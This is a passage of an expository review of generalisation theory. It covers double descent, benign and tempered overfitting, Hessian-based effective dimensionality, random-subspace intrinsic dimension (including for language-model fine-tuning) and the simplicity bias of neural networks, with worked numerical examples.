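With a tuned ridge penalty, the error still rises with p because the signal is spread more thinly, but the peak disappears. Tuning helps greatly near the threshold but very little far beyond it. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) proved in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that with isotropic features, the best ridge penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every ratio of features to examples. Finding this penalty doesn't require knowing the noise level or the true coefficients. Choosing λ by cross-validation, which means repeatedly predicting examples left out of the training set, works equally well in the limit of large datasets. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (2020) studies the same idea. Tuned weight decay also helps language models when text is scarce.

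Hastie and colleagues also found a setting in which the best penalty is zero. The features are many noisy readings of a few hidden variables, and the outcome depends on those variables, so each new feature adds information about them. The test error can fall steadily as features are added beyond the threshold, and with enough of them the minimum-norm solution does at least as well as ridge regression with any penalty. This resembles what people see in large networks much more than the isotropic case does.

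### Is the second descent real?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that the second descent in simpler methods comes from counting two different things on one axis. In their clearest example, experimenters first make a single decision tree bigger. When it fits every training example and can't usefully grow any more, they start adding trees and averaging their predictions. Both steps increase the total number of leaves, which is why it looks like a single measure of size. The error falls a second time because of the averaging, and it would fall earlier if the experimenters began adding trees earlier.

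Curth and colleagues made a similar argument about linear regression. Until the number of features reaches the number of training examples, n, each new feature gives the model another direction to fit. Above that threshold, the model always fits exactly n directions, and new features only change which directions those are. The researchers therefore measured the effective number of parameters a model uses when it predicts new examples. When they plotted the error against that number, the double descent curves took more traditional shapes.

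This is a good objection to the idea that double descent overturns classical statistics. It doesn't dispute the measurements, and it deals with trees, boosting and linear regression, not deep networks. It also fits well with Hastie and colleagues' explanation of why the error from noise falls. With more features, the minimum-norm solution can match the same outcomes with smaller coefficients, so adding parameters makes the model more regularised. On either account, the parameter count is a poor measure of the fitted model's flexibility.

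*Double Descent* (2024), a statistical critique, goes further and attributes the phenomenon to underfitting, noting that it appears only if the sequence of models contains some "dross". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against overinterpreting the linear formula, because it takes features as given, while deep networks learn their own. Double descent also doesn't imply that a larger model is always better, as the isotropic example shows.

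### Hiding the noise where it does no harm

With isotropic features, a model large enough to make the noise harmless also loses most of the signal. Real features are rarely isotropic. Usually a few combinations of them vary a lot and many others vary only a little. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) asked when this unevenness allows the minimum-norm solution to fit all the noise and still predict almost as well as the best linear rule. They called this benign overfitting.

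Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, illustrate the idea by fitting a curve. The true curve is cos(3x), and the training set consists of 60 points with noise added. The features are the cosines cos(x), cos(2x), cos(3x) and so on:

- With two features, the model can't represent the curve.
- With three, it fits best.
- With 50, close to the number of points, it swings wildly.
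- With 2,000, it goes through every point but is close to zero everywhere else, having learned almost nothing.
- With the same 2,000 features, but with the m-th one divided by m, it follows the true curve and leaves it only for narrow spikes at the noisy points.

Dividing by m shrinks the fast waves more than the slow ones, so a fast wave needs a larger coefficient to contribute the same amount. The minimum-norm solution keeps the coefficients small overall, so it fits the broad shape with slow waves. It spreads the remainder, which is mostly noise, across hundreds of fast waves that cancel out between the training points.

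To say how many such directions a model needs, Bartlett and colleagues use two versions of effective rank, a measure of how many directions share the variance of the data. Let λ₁, λ₂, … now be the variances of the features in perpendicular directions, from largest to smallest. After setting aside the k largest, the effective ranks of the remaining directions, or tail, are

rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁

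Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λ²ₖ₊₁ + λ²ₖ₊₂ + …)

If the tail consists of m directions with equal variance, rₖ and Rₖ both equal m. If one direction has nearly all the tail's variance, both are close to 1, however many directions there are. In general, Rₖ is at least as large as rₖ.

The smaller rank determines where to split the directions. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. If k* is small compared with n, the error from noise is, up to constant factors,

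σ²(k*/n + n/R)

where R is the larger effective rank of the tail beyond k*. The term k*/n is the usual cost of estimating k* coefficients from n examples. The term n/R is the cost of the noise that the model has stored in the tail, and it is small because a new example has almost nothing in common with the old ones in those directions.

Suppose there are 100 examples and five directions with variance 1, followed by 100,000 directions with variance 0.00001. Before all five large directions are set aside, the effective rank rₖ is at most 6. After that it jumps to 100,000, so k* is 5. The error from noise is then of the order of

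σ²(5/100 + 100/100,000) = 0.051σ²

The model has fitted every outcome exactly, at about the cost of an ordinary regression on five features. Now replace the tail with 200 directions of variance 0.005, which have the same total variance. The result is

σ²(5/100 + 100/200) = 0.55σ²

The noise now adds roughly ten times as much error, and the constant factors that the formula leaves out could increase it further. (The exact formula gave 1.01σ² for 200 isotropic directions and 100 examples.) If the constant b is more than 2, a tail of 200 doesn't meet the theorem's condition, and the theorem only guarantees that the error is at least some fixed fraction of σ². Benign overfitting therefore needs far more parameters than examples.

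To predict well, the fit must preserve the signal as well as keep the noise harmless. Bartlett and colleagues therefore require r₀, the total variance divided by the largest variance, to be small compared with n. In the example with the long tail, r₀ is 6 and n is 100. Tsigler and Bartlett explain that this matters because the tail acts on the large directions like a ridge penalty whose strength is the tail's total variance. In the example that total is 1, so the fit keeps about 100/(100 + 1), or 99%, of each coefficient in the five large directions. If each of the 100,000 small variances were 0.01 instead, the total would be 1,000 and the fit would keep only about 9%. In either case, the fit loses any signal that lies in the tail itself.

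The tail can even regularise too strongly. Tsigler and Bartlett show that the best ridge penalty is then negative, because it has to undo part of the penalty that the tail already imposes. Their results also make it clear how little the parameter count has to do with the outcome. Adding features that never vary would increase p and change nothing. What counts is the number of large directions, the effective rank of the tail and its total variance. (Researchers have defined a similar effective dimensionality for networks, using the curvature of the loss.)

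It is less clear how often real data meet these conditions. The tail must contain many directions whose variances add up to little. With infinitely many directions and a fixed distribution, Bartlett and colleagues found that a model can fit noisy data exactly and still predict well only in a narrow family of cases, such as when the kth largest variance is proportional to 1/(k ln²(k+1)). If the variances shrink like 1/k², the noise substantially worsens predictions, and if they shrink like 1/k, their sum is infinite. The conditions are easier to meet with a finite but very large number of directions. Even if the main variances shrink very quickly, adding a little independent noise to every feature is enough, provided there are far more features than examples and the added noise is neither too strong nor vanishingly weak.

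Bartlett and colleagues did not claim to have explained deep networks. Their proof assumes the features are combinations of independent variables, an assumption that fails even for infinitely wide networks, which otherwise behave like linear models. Tsigler and Bartlett later replaced it with a weaker one. Choosing the solution with the smallest sum of squares also matters. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that for other measures of size, such as the sum of absolute values, overfitting can be benign with Gaussian features but not with others, or the reverse.

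### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Networks that fit noisy labels generally predict less accurately as a result, though the harm is smaller than classical theory would suggest. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) proposed classifying overfitting by what happens to test error as the training set grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the lowest achievable level. It is catastrophic if the error grows without bound or, in classification, if the model ends up no better than guessing. It is tempered if the error settles above the lowest achievable level but well below catastrophic levels.

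The nearest-neighbour method, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example, shows how tempered overfitting works. Suppose someone flips 20% of the training labels in a task with two classes that are otherwise easy to tell apart. With enough data, the nearest training example is almost identical to the new one, but its label is still wrong 20% of the time, so the method gets 20% of new cases wrong however much data is added. Taking a vote among several neighbours would bring the error down to zero if the number of neighbours grew slowly with the amount of data.

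Mallinar and colleagues used an approximate formula from statistical physics to work out how kernel regression overfits. The eigenvalues of the kernel play the role that variances play in linear regression. If the i-th eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/i^α for some α greater than 1, the test error without a ridge penalty approaches ασ², where the lowest possible error is σ². The kernels of infinitely wide ReLU networks, whose units replace negative sums with zero, have α = 1 + 1/d for data with d dimensions. For these kernels, fitting the noise adds 100% to the lowest possible error in one dimension, 10% in ten and 1% in a hundred. The popular Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues shrink much faster, overfits catastrophically. A fixed positive ridge penalty makes overfitting benign in all these cases.

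They then tested real networks, including a large ResNet that had to sort CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and vehicles. They flipped between none and half of the training labels, trained the network until it fitted every label, including the flipped ones, and measured its error on correctly labelled test images. The error rose with the share of flipped labels, and it stayed well above zero as the training set grew from 5,000 to 40,000 images. Sorting the photographs into all ten CIFAR-10 classes gave the same result. So did a far easier task, in which every example had the same true label and a three-layer network only had to learn to always give that label. Even a small share of false labels prevented it from doing so.

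Stopping training early helped. On photographs of house numbers, networks stopped at the best point came close to benign behaviour as the training set grew, while those trained until they fitted every label remained tempered. On handwritten digits, stopping after a single epoch avoided most of the harm. These datasets are all of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues note that larger ones may behave differently.

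The result of Mallinar and colleagues is compatible with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues. It applies when the dimension of the data stays fixed as the number of examples grows, whereas benign overfitting is most common when there are more dimensions than examples. Small datasets are often like this, so the theory of benign overfitting may describe them better, as long as the signal lies in a few strong directions.

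Later proofs for ReLU networks with one hidden layer support this role for dimension. Kornowski, Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2023 that when such networks classify examples with noisy labels, overfitting is tempered for one-dimensional inputs and becomes benign in high dimensions. Joshi, Vardi and Srebro found that in regression with a single input, the severity of overfitting can depend on how one measures error. Among networks that fit the data exactly, the one with the smallest weights overfits in a tempered way when measured by mean absolute error, but catastrophically when measured by mean squared error.

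In 2023, Wen, Teng and Zhang reported that a ResNet trained without added false labels overfitted benignly on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. This agrees with the results of Zhang and colleagues, whose unregularised networks lost accuracy late in training on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the ratio of parameters to examples. ImageNet has over a million training images, so a standard network is only mildly overparameterised, and they proved for a simplified model that label noise is harmful in that case. Most of CIFAR-10's original labels are correct, so there is little noise to fit, which would explain the apparent conflict with the finding of Mallinar and colleagues.

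### When fitting the noise is necessary

Benign overfitting is at best harmless, but fitting noise can also be necessary for good predictions. In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) proved that for some linear problems with at least as many features as examples, every method with near-optimal predictions must have a training error far below the noise level. For others, every such method must leave most of the noise unfitted.

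They assume that the true coefficients come from a known probability distribution, the prior. The best predictor is then the average of all the coefficients that could have produced the data, weighted by how probable each is. Any method that predicts nearly as well must have nearly the same training error. Cheng and Barber show that this training error lies between

σ⁴/(V + σ²) and σ⁴/(1/J + σ²)

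Here V is the average squared size of the signal in the training outcomes. J is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the prior concentrates on particular signals, and 1/J is never larger than V. Fitting the data more closely than the noise level is necessary when σ² is below 1/J and harmful when σ² is above V.

Suppose the prior has no useful structure, with all the coefficients independent and equally variable, and there are twice as many features as examples. For a large problem scaled so that V is 1, 1/J is 0.5. If the noise variance is 0.01, the best predictor has a training error of between 1% and 2% of the noise variance, so it fits the data almost exactly. At this noise level, even small differences between outcomes are mostly signal, and smoothing them away would hurt predictions more than it helped. If the noise variance is 10, the best predictor's training error is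 between 91% and 95% of the noise variance.

The answer is different when the data have low-dimensional structure. Suppose there are 100 examples, only five of the features matter, and the modeller knows which five. Even if the noise variance is 0.01, the best predictor's training error is about 95% of that variance, because five coefficients can't fit much of the noise. For this reason, Cheng and Barber describe V and 1/J as capturing a kind of effective dimension. They found no simple rule between the two thresholds, and in one simulation the training error as a share of the noise variance rose and fell as the noise increased. Extending the result beyond linear models remains an open problem.

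## How many of a network's parameters do the data determine?

In linear regression, the harm from fitting noise depends mostly on how the data vary in different directions. Researchers have tried to measure something similar for deep networks by counting the independent combinations of parameters that the training data determine. Several methods exist for counting them, and their results can differ greatly.

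### At most one direction per example

If a linear model with two parameters, β₁ and β₂, is trained on one example whose features are both 1 and whose outcome is 2, an exact fit requires β₁ + β₂ = 2. The example gives no information about β₁ − β₂, because raising one parameter by 5 and lowering the other by 5 leaves the prediction unchanged.

The same reasoning works for n examples and k parameters. If X is the table of training features, changing the parameters by v leaves every training prediction unchanged when Xv = 0. This gives n equations in k unknowns, so if k is larger than n, the solutions form a space of at least k − n dimensions. With 100 examples and 1,000 parameters, the data leave at least 900 independent directions undetermined, whatever the outcomes were.

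*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) puts this in Bayesian terms. The posterior is the prior distribution over the parameters, updated with the data. The paper proves that if the prior is normal with equal variance in every direction, the posterior variance equals the prior variance in k − n directions. In the two-parameter example, if the prior and the noise both have variance 1, the posterior variance is 1/3 in the direction where both parameters rise together and still 1 in the direction where one rises as the other falls.

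The directions that the data leave undetermined can still affect predictions. If a new example has the features 1 and −1, its prediction is β₁ − β₂, which the data did not determine. In the isotropic regression with 1,000 features and 100 examples, 90% of the signal lay in such directions on average, and the model did not capture it. These directions have little effect on predictions only if new inputs, like the training inputs, hardly vary along them.

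### Counting by curvature

Data usually determine some directions in parameter space firmly and others only slightly, so a useful count of determined parameters has to include fractions. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, measures how firmly the data determine each direction. It has one row and one column per parameter, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves in perpendicular directions. Where an eigenvalue is large, even a small move along its direction raises the loss a lot.

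David MacKay used these eigenvalues in 1992 to define the effective dimensionality of a neural network:

effective dimensionality = λ₁/(λ₁ + z) + λ₂/(λ₂ + z) + … + λₖ/(λₖ + z)

The constant z sets how much curvature a direction needs to count as determined. An eigenvalue far above z adds about 1 to the total, and one far below it adds almost nothing. In Bayesian linear regression, z is 1 divided by the prior variance, and each term is the fraction of the prior variance that the data remove. In the two-parameter example, λ is 2 and z is 1, so the term is 2/3, which matches the drop in variance from 1 to 1/3.

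Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and the three largest eigenvalues are 100, 10 and 1. The table gives the effective dimensionality for two possible values of the other 997 eigenvalues.

| z | Other 997 eigenvalues are 0.0001 | Other 997 eigenvalues are 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| 0.01 | 12.9 | 501.5 |
| 0.0001 | 501.5 | 990.1 |

With z = 1, the three large eigenvalues contribute 2.4. The other 997 contribute 0.1 in one case and 9.9 in the other, although each is tiny in both. The choice of z matters even more, so a single value of effective dimensionality means little. The measure is more useful for comparing models at the same z.

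Maddox and colleagues tested whether a network's parameters can move along flat directions without changing its predictions. They trained a small network with 2,181 parameters to classify 1,000 points in a spiral pattern. They then moved the parameters a distance of about 10, half the length of the whole parameter vector, along the 500 flattest directions. The network still gave every point the same label. Moving the parameters only 0.1 along the three steepest directions substantially shifted the boundary between the classes. The inputs had only two dimensions, so new points could not differ much from the training points, but Maddox and colleagues report comparable results for an image network on CIFAR-10.

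Their main experiment varied the width of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. As the network grew wider, the test loss showed double descent. Once the training loss was close to zero, effective dimensionality followed the test loss. It was high for networks that could only just fit the data and fell as width increased. Computing it requires only the training data, so it could in principle help choose between models without a validation set.

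The experiments also varied depth. Wide but shallow networks reached a low training loss but had a high test loss and a high effective dimensionality. Deeper networks had a lower test loss and a lower effective dimensionality. Networks with the same number of parameters could therefore differ considerably in how well they predicted.

Among networks with a training loss below 0.1, effective dimensionality had a correlation of 0.94 with test loss when only width varied, and 0.93 when depth varied too. The correlations were about as high for the logarithm of the path norm, which measures the size of the weights along all routes from input to output, at 0.94 and 0.98. Although the correlations alone don't favor effective dimensionality, Maddox and colleagues prefer it because it has a clearer interpretation and, in their view, depends less on experimental details.

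For ResNet-18, they computed only 100 eigenvalues, reasoning that most of the others are close to zero. This shortcut can change the result substantially. In the example above with eigenvalues of 0.01 and z = 1, it would give 3.4 instead of 12.3. But they found a similar pattern in small networks for which they could compute every eigenvalue.

The measure also depends on how the network is parameterised. Consider a network with one hidden unit and the output w₂ · max(0, w₁x), trained on the single example x = 1 with outcome 1. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same function as setting w₁ to 10 and w₂ to 0.1. But with half the squared error as the loss and z = 1, the effective dimensionality is 0.67 for the first setting and 0.99 for the second. Maddox and colleagues therefore compare only models with the same parameterisation.

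They also compare only models with a low training loss, since a network whose output doesn't depend on its input can have a very low effective dimensionality even though it has learned nothing. Even among models with a low training loss, confidence can affect the effective dimensionality. In a task with two classes, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. This curvature falls from 0.09 at p = 0.9 to about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so longer training can flatten the loss without changing which class the network predicts.

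Some theory supports the idea that a few steep directions matter more than the parameter count. *Dimension Independent Generalization Error by Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chen, Liu and Tong, 2021) gives conditions under which the generalization error grows at most like a power of the logarithm of the number of parameters. The main condition is that the Hessian's eigenvalues shrink quickly. The loss must also be nearly bowl-shaped around the best solution, and training must stay in that region.

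### Training in a random subspace

The Hessian describes the loss around one trained solution. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, instead measured how many directions training needs in order to find a solution. They wrote the network's D parameters as

θ = θ₀ + Pφ

Here θ₀ holds the random starting values and P is a fixed random table with D rows and d columns. Training adjusts only the d numbers in φ, so the parameters can move in only d random directions. The subspace dimension is the smallest d that reaches a set share of full performance, usually 90%. (Li and colleagues called it the intrinsic dimension, which is easy to confuse with the intrinsic dimension of the data.)

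They illustrate the method with 1,000 parameters, of which the first hundred must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. These ten conditions leave a 990-dimensional set of solutions. Training succeeded as soon as it could move the parameters in 10 random directions. In three dimensions, a random line almost always meets a given infinite plane but misses a given line. More generally, in D dimensions, a random flat slice of d dimensions almost always meets a flat solution set of s dimensions if d + s is at least D. Here D is 1,000 and s is 990, so 10 random directions are enough.

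The table gives some of their results. LeNet and SqueezeNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

| Task | Network | Parameters | Subspace dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits | LeNet | 44,426 | 290 |
| MNIST, same reordering of pixels in every image | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST, same reordering of pixels in every image | LeNet | 44,426 | 1,400 |
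| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | SqueezeNet | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The dimension depends on both the task and the network. Reordering the pixels doesn't change it for a fully connected network, which doesn't use information about which pixels are neighbours, but it removes LeNet's advantage. Random labels raise the dimension from 750 to 190,000, so this measure separates learning digits from memorising labels, which VC dimension can't do. (For random labels, Li and colleagues used training accuracy.) The 190,000 dimensions amount to 3.8 for each of the 50,000 labels. With a tenth of the images, the network needed 18 per label.

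Network size had little effect on the subspace dimension. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24.1, while the subspace dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, and some of that variation may be noise. Li and colleagues concluded that nearly every extra parameter only adds another direction in which the solution is free to move.

The 90% cut-off makes the numbers look smaller, however. For MNIST it means classifying 90% of the digits correctly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a good network does far better. When they required full performance, the dimension varied widely and was sometimes almost as high as the parameter count. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet needed 1,000 to 2,000 directions to reach 90% of LeNet's accuracy, but 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own.

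*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues, 2026) defines intrinsic dimension exactly, as the smallest d for which a random d-dimensional slice meets the set of solutions with probability one. The paper proves that this number stays the same under any invertible linear change of the parameters, including the rescaling that moved the Hessian measure from 0.67 to 0.99. But if all the solutions lie within some finite distance of the origin, the definition gives the full number of parameters, however easy the task. Araya and colleagues therefore suggest either allowing a small chance that the slice misses the set or slightly enlarging the set.

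### Why pretrained language models need so few directions

A pretrained language model has already learned from a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the random-subspace method to fine-tuning, with θ₀ now holding the pretrained parameters. One task, MRPC, is to determine whether two sentences mean the same thing, and has about 3,700 training examples. The other, QQP, is to do the same for two questions, and has about 363,000. The table shows how many directions four models of the time needed to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning.

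| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million parameters. These direction counts come from a version of the method that uses some of its adjustable numbers to scale the changes in each layer. Without this scaling, RoBERTa-Large needed 322 directions for MRPC, and the count for QQP was still 774.

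The cut-off is again lenient. If full fine-tuning gets 85% right, a model needs only 76.5% to pass. In a task with two equally common answers, guessing gets 50%, so a model can pass with about three quarters of full fine-tuning's improvement over guessing.

Larger models generally needed fewer directions. The same trend appeared on MRPC across more than a dozen existing models, but those models also differed in how they had been pretrained. Aghajanyan and colleagues say that the ideal experiment, training models of many sizes in the same way, was too expensive. To test the effect of pretraining more directly, they trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured its subspace dimension every 10,000 steps. On six tasks, the dimension fell as pretraining went on.

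A better starting point probably explains part of this. *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* (2022) found that the chance of reaching a target loss by training in a random subspace jumps from 0 to 1 around a threshold dimension. The threshold is higher when the target loss is lower, but it falls when training starts from a lower loss. A few hundred directions are therefore enough to fine-tune a pretrained RoBERTa but wouldn't be enough to pretrain it.

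Aghajanyan and colleagues also derived a bound on the generalisation gap that grows like √(d/m), where d is the subspace dimension and m is the number of examples. The bound doesn't include the model's total number of parameters, but this form also omits constants, including the precision of each stored number. The standard bound for a finite set of N possible models, about √(ln N / 2m), accounts for precision through N. For MRPC, 207 directions stored as 32-bit numbers allow 2^(32 × 207) models. With 3,700 examples, the bound is then 79 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. For QQP, with 774 directions and 363,000 examples, it is an informative 15 points.

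Both bounds hold only for a model trained inside the subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all the parameters, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet proved that these changes effectively stay in a space of such low dimension.

### Counting directions layer by layer

*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, May 2026) proposed a measure called Riemannian dimension, which uses the features that a trained network computes in each layer. Suppose a layer receives 4,096 features that vary in only 12 directions across the training examples. Each unit in the layer computes a weighted sum of these features, so changing its weights in the other 4,084 directions has no effect on the training predictions. This is the k − n argument applied within a layer, except that the network has learned the features, so training can reduce the number of directions they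 occupy.

Leaving out some smaller terms, the definition is

Riemannian dimension = the sum over layers of (units in the layer + units in the layer before) × effective dimension of the incoming features

The effective dimension of the features counts only directions in which they vary by more than a chosen resolution, and it counts directions with more variance more heavily. It is related to the effective rank that Bartlett and colleagues used for the inputs of a linear model. The formula multiplies the effective dimension by the sum of the units in the layer and the units in the layer before. The first product counts the weights along these directions, and the second counts the parameters needed to identify the directions, which are unknown before training. A layer with 4,096 units and 4,096 incoming features has about 16.8 million weights. If the features vary in 12 directions, the formula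 gives 12 × (4,096 + 4,096), or about 98,000, before weighting for variance.

Li and Xu trained fully connected networks with nine hidden layers on MNIST. They fixed the first two hidden layers at 2,048 units and gave the other seven a common width of between 64 and 4,096. This table gives the effective rank, their term for the number of feature directions above the resolution.

| Features from | Width 64 | Width 512 | Width 4,096 |
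|---|---|---|---|
| Second hidden layer (always 2,048 units) | 2,048 | 2,019 | 1,009 |
| Third hidden layer | 61 | 85 | 59 |
| Fourth hidden layer | 23 | 33 | 22 |
| Sixth hidden layer | 15 | 15 | 13 |
| Ninth hidden layer | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Total over all layers, including the input | 4,970 | 4,969 | 3,908 |

The later layers used roughly the same number of directions at every width, even though the widest had 64 times as many units as the narrowest. Nearly all of the fall in the total came from the second hidden layer, whose width never changed.

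The next table compares the resulting Riemannian dimension with an upper bound on the VC dimension. The last column gives the generalisation gap in percentage points.

| Width | Parameters (millions) | Riemannian dimension (millions) | VC bound (millions) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 | 64.3 | 930 | 2.05 |
| 512 | 8.4 | 53.2 | 1,345 | 1.86 |
| 2,048 | 35.2 | 49.7 | 6,116 | 1.60 |
| 4,096 | 114.9 | 48.0 | 21,330 | 2.10 |

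The VC bound grows 23-fold from the narrowest network to the widest, while the Riemannian dimension falls by a quarter. Unlike VC dimension, Riemannian dimension depends on the trained weights and the data, and in this respect it is the better measure.

The Riemannian dimension is still far too large to explain why these networks predict well. It is below the parameter count only in the widest network. Li and Xu's bound on the generalisation gap is roughly the square root of the Riemannian dimension divided by the number of examples. For a dimension of 48 million and MNIST's 60,000 training images, the bound is about 28, or 2,800 percentage points, while the actual gap is about 2 percentage points. The gap also shows no steady trend with width, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the dimension tracks the gap.

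Their ResNet results on CIFAR-10 look more promising, but may partly reflect the way the dimension was measured. From 20 layers to 110, the gap fell from 7.5 points to 5.8 and the Riemannian dimension from 8.8 million to 2.6 million. To save memory, Li and Xu approximated the features with random combinations, usually one for every eight features, which limited the effective rank to an eighth of the number of features. Every layer they list for ResNet-20 is exactly at that limit. They also report 384 directions for the input images in ResNet-20 and none in ResNet-110. Both networks learned from the same photographs, so the drop must come from the resolution and the scaling by the network's weights. Part of the apparent compression in deeper layers may have the same cause.

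The version of the bound that holds without further assumptions uses the features of all possible inputs, which nobody can observe. To compute it from the training examples alone, one must assume that new inputs produce features in nearly the same directions as the training examples do. Li and Xu leave open whether one can prove this assumption from simpler properties of the features.

### Where the counts can disagree

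All three measures exclude parameter changes that don't affect the training predictions, and all three can stay the same or fall as a network grows. They can agree closely in simple cases. For Li and colleagues' problem with ten sums, the Hessian of the squared-error loss has ten eigenvalues of 200 and 990 of zero. With z = 1, the effective dimensionality is 9.95, close to the subspace dimension of 10. But dividing the loss by 10,000 lowers the effective dimensionality to 0.2, while the subspace dimension stays at 10 because the solutions haven't changed.

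The two measures can also disagree completely, because curvature is local, while a random slice has to reach the solutions from far away. Suppose a model has 1,000 parameters and its loss is zero whenever they lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. Inside this region the loss is flat in every direction, so the effective dimensionality is zero. But if the starting parameters are standard normal variables, even a random slice with 999 dimensions misses the region about a third of the time. Measured with random slices, the problem therefore needs all 1,000 directions. The Hessian can also miss curvature that appears only in derivatives beyond the second, which a measure called the learning coefficient takes into account.

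The experiments also suggest different effects of network size. Effective dimensionality fell as ResNet-18 grew wider, while the subspace dimension of fully connected networks on MNIST barely changed. The networks and datasets were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But a falling dimension would suggest that larger networks find simpler solutions, while a constant one would suggest only that the extra parameters do no harm.

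None of the measures can detect a change in the inputs. If a hospital's new patients vary in ways that its training patients did not, the directions that the training data did not determine start to affect predictions, but the Hessian and the features on the training set stay the same. Subspace dimension uses held-out accuracy, but that usually doesn't reveal such changes either.

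## Why do networks find solutions that generalise among the many that fit?

A large network can fit a small training set in an enormous number of ways. By the obvious count, nearly all of them predict new data no better than a coin toss, yet training usually ends at one of the better ones. This is partly because the obvious count is the wrong one to use. Researchers still disagree about how much gradient descent contributes, and the answer seems to depend on the number of training examples.

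### Counting functions and counting parameter settings

Mingard and colleagues studied the problem on a task small enough to count all the possible functions. Each input is a string of seven bits, and the network has to label it 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) ways to label them all, and each way is a different function. The network trains on 64 labelled inputs and predicts the labels of the other 64.

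On simple tasks, the ten-layer network in the experiment did far better than chance on unseen inputs, although it could represent all 2¹²⁸ functions. By the counting argument for overfitting, it should have failed. The 64 observed labels are consistent with 2⁶⁴ functions, one for each way of labelling the other 64 inputs. Half of these functions are right on any given unseen input, so one picked at random gets 50% of the unseen inputs right on average. Only about one in 220 billion gets at least 58 of the 64 right.

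The argument fails because training chooses parameters, not functions, and some functions correspond to many more parameter settings than others. For example, a single unit with two binary inputs outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. If each of the three parameters can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 settings. Suppose the training data label the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) as 0, and we want to know what the trained unit will output for (1, 1).

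Two functions fit. One always outputs 0, and the other outputs 1 only for (1, 1). Of the 27 settings, 12 produce the constant function and only one (w₁ = w₂ = 1, b = −1) produces the other. A setting drawn at random from the 13 that fit therefore has a 92% chance of outputting 0 for (1, 1), compared with 50% if the two functions were equally likely.

This helps only if the true label is 0. If the task were to detect when both inputs are 1, the same imbalance would make the unit fail. Counting parameter settings shows that a network has an inductive bias, but whether the bias is useful depends on the task.

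### Simple functions fill more of the parameter space

To measure this bias, Mingard and colleagues drew 100 million random parameter settings for their seven-bit network and recorded which function each one produced. They measured a function's complexity K by how far its list of 128 outputs can be compressed, using a method similar to the one behind zip files. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose:

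P(f) ∝ 2^(−K)

The number of functions with complexity K grows like 2^K, which roughly cancels the drop in each function's probability. There are about a thousand times as many functions that take 20 bits to describe as functions that take 10, but each is about a thousandth as likely. A random network is therefore almost equally likely to produce a simple function or a complex one, whereas a function picked at random is almost certain to be complex.

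To test whether a bias towards simple functions causes good predictions or only correlates with them, Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias. In networks whose units use the tanh function, larger random starting weights make complex functions more likely. When the standard deviation of the starting weights was 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but that was not enough to offset the greater number of complex functions. After training to zero error on the same 64 labels, these networks predicted simple targets much worse than networks with small starting weights. Both kinds predicted very complex targets badly.

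The same change also raised the test error on real images, in networks that had fitted every label in training sets of 1,000 images from MNIST and 5,000 from CIFAR-10. These datasets are too large for anyone to count the functions, so this evidence is less direct, but it supports the same conclusion.

### Guessing until a network fits

Gradient descent might still explain most of this generalisation, by steering towards simple functions. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* by replacing gradient descent with "guess and check", which redraws all the parameters at random until the network classifies every training image correctly. The network had more than 10,000 parameters and had to distinguish two kinds of image after seeing between 2 and 32 training images. It could have fitted those images while getting 10,000 test images wrong, but guessing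 rarely found such bad solutions, and its test accuracy was comparable to that of gradient descent.

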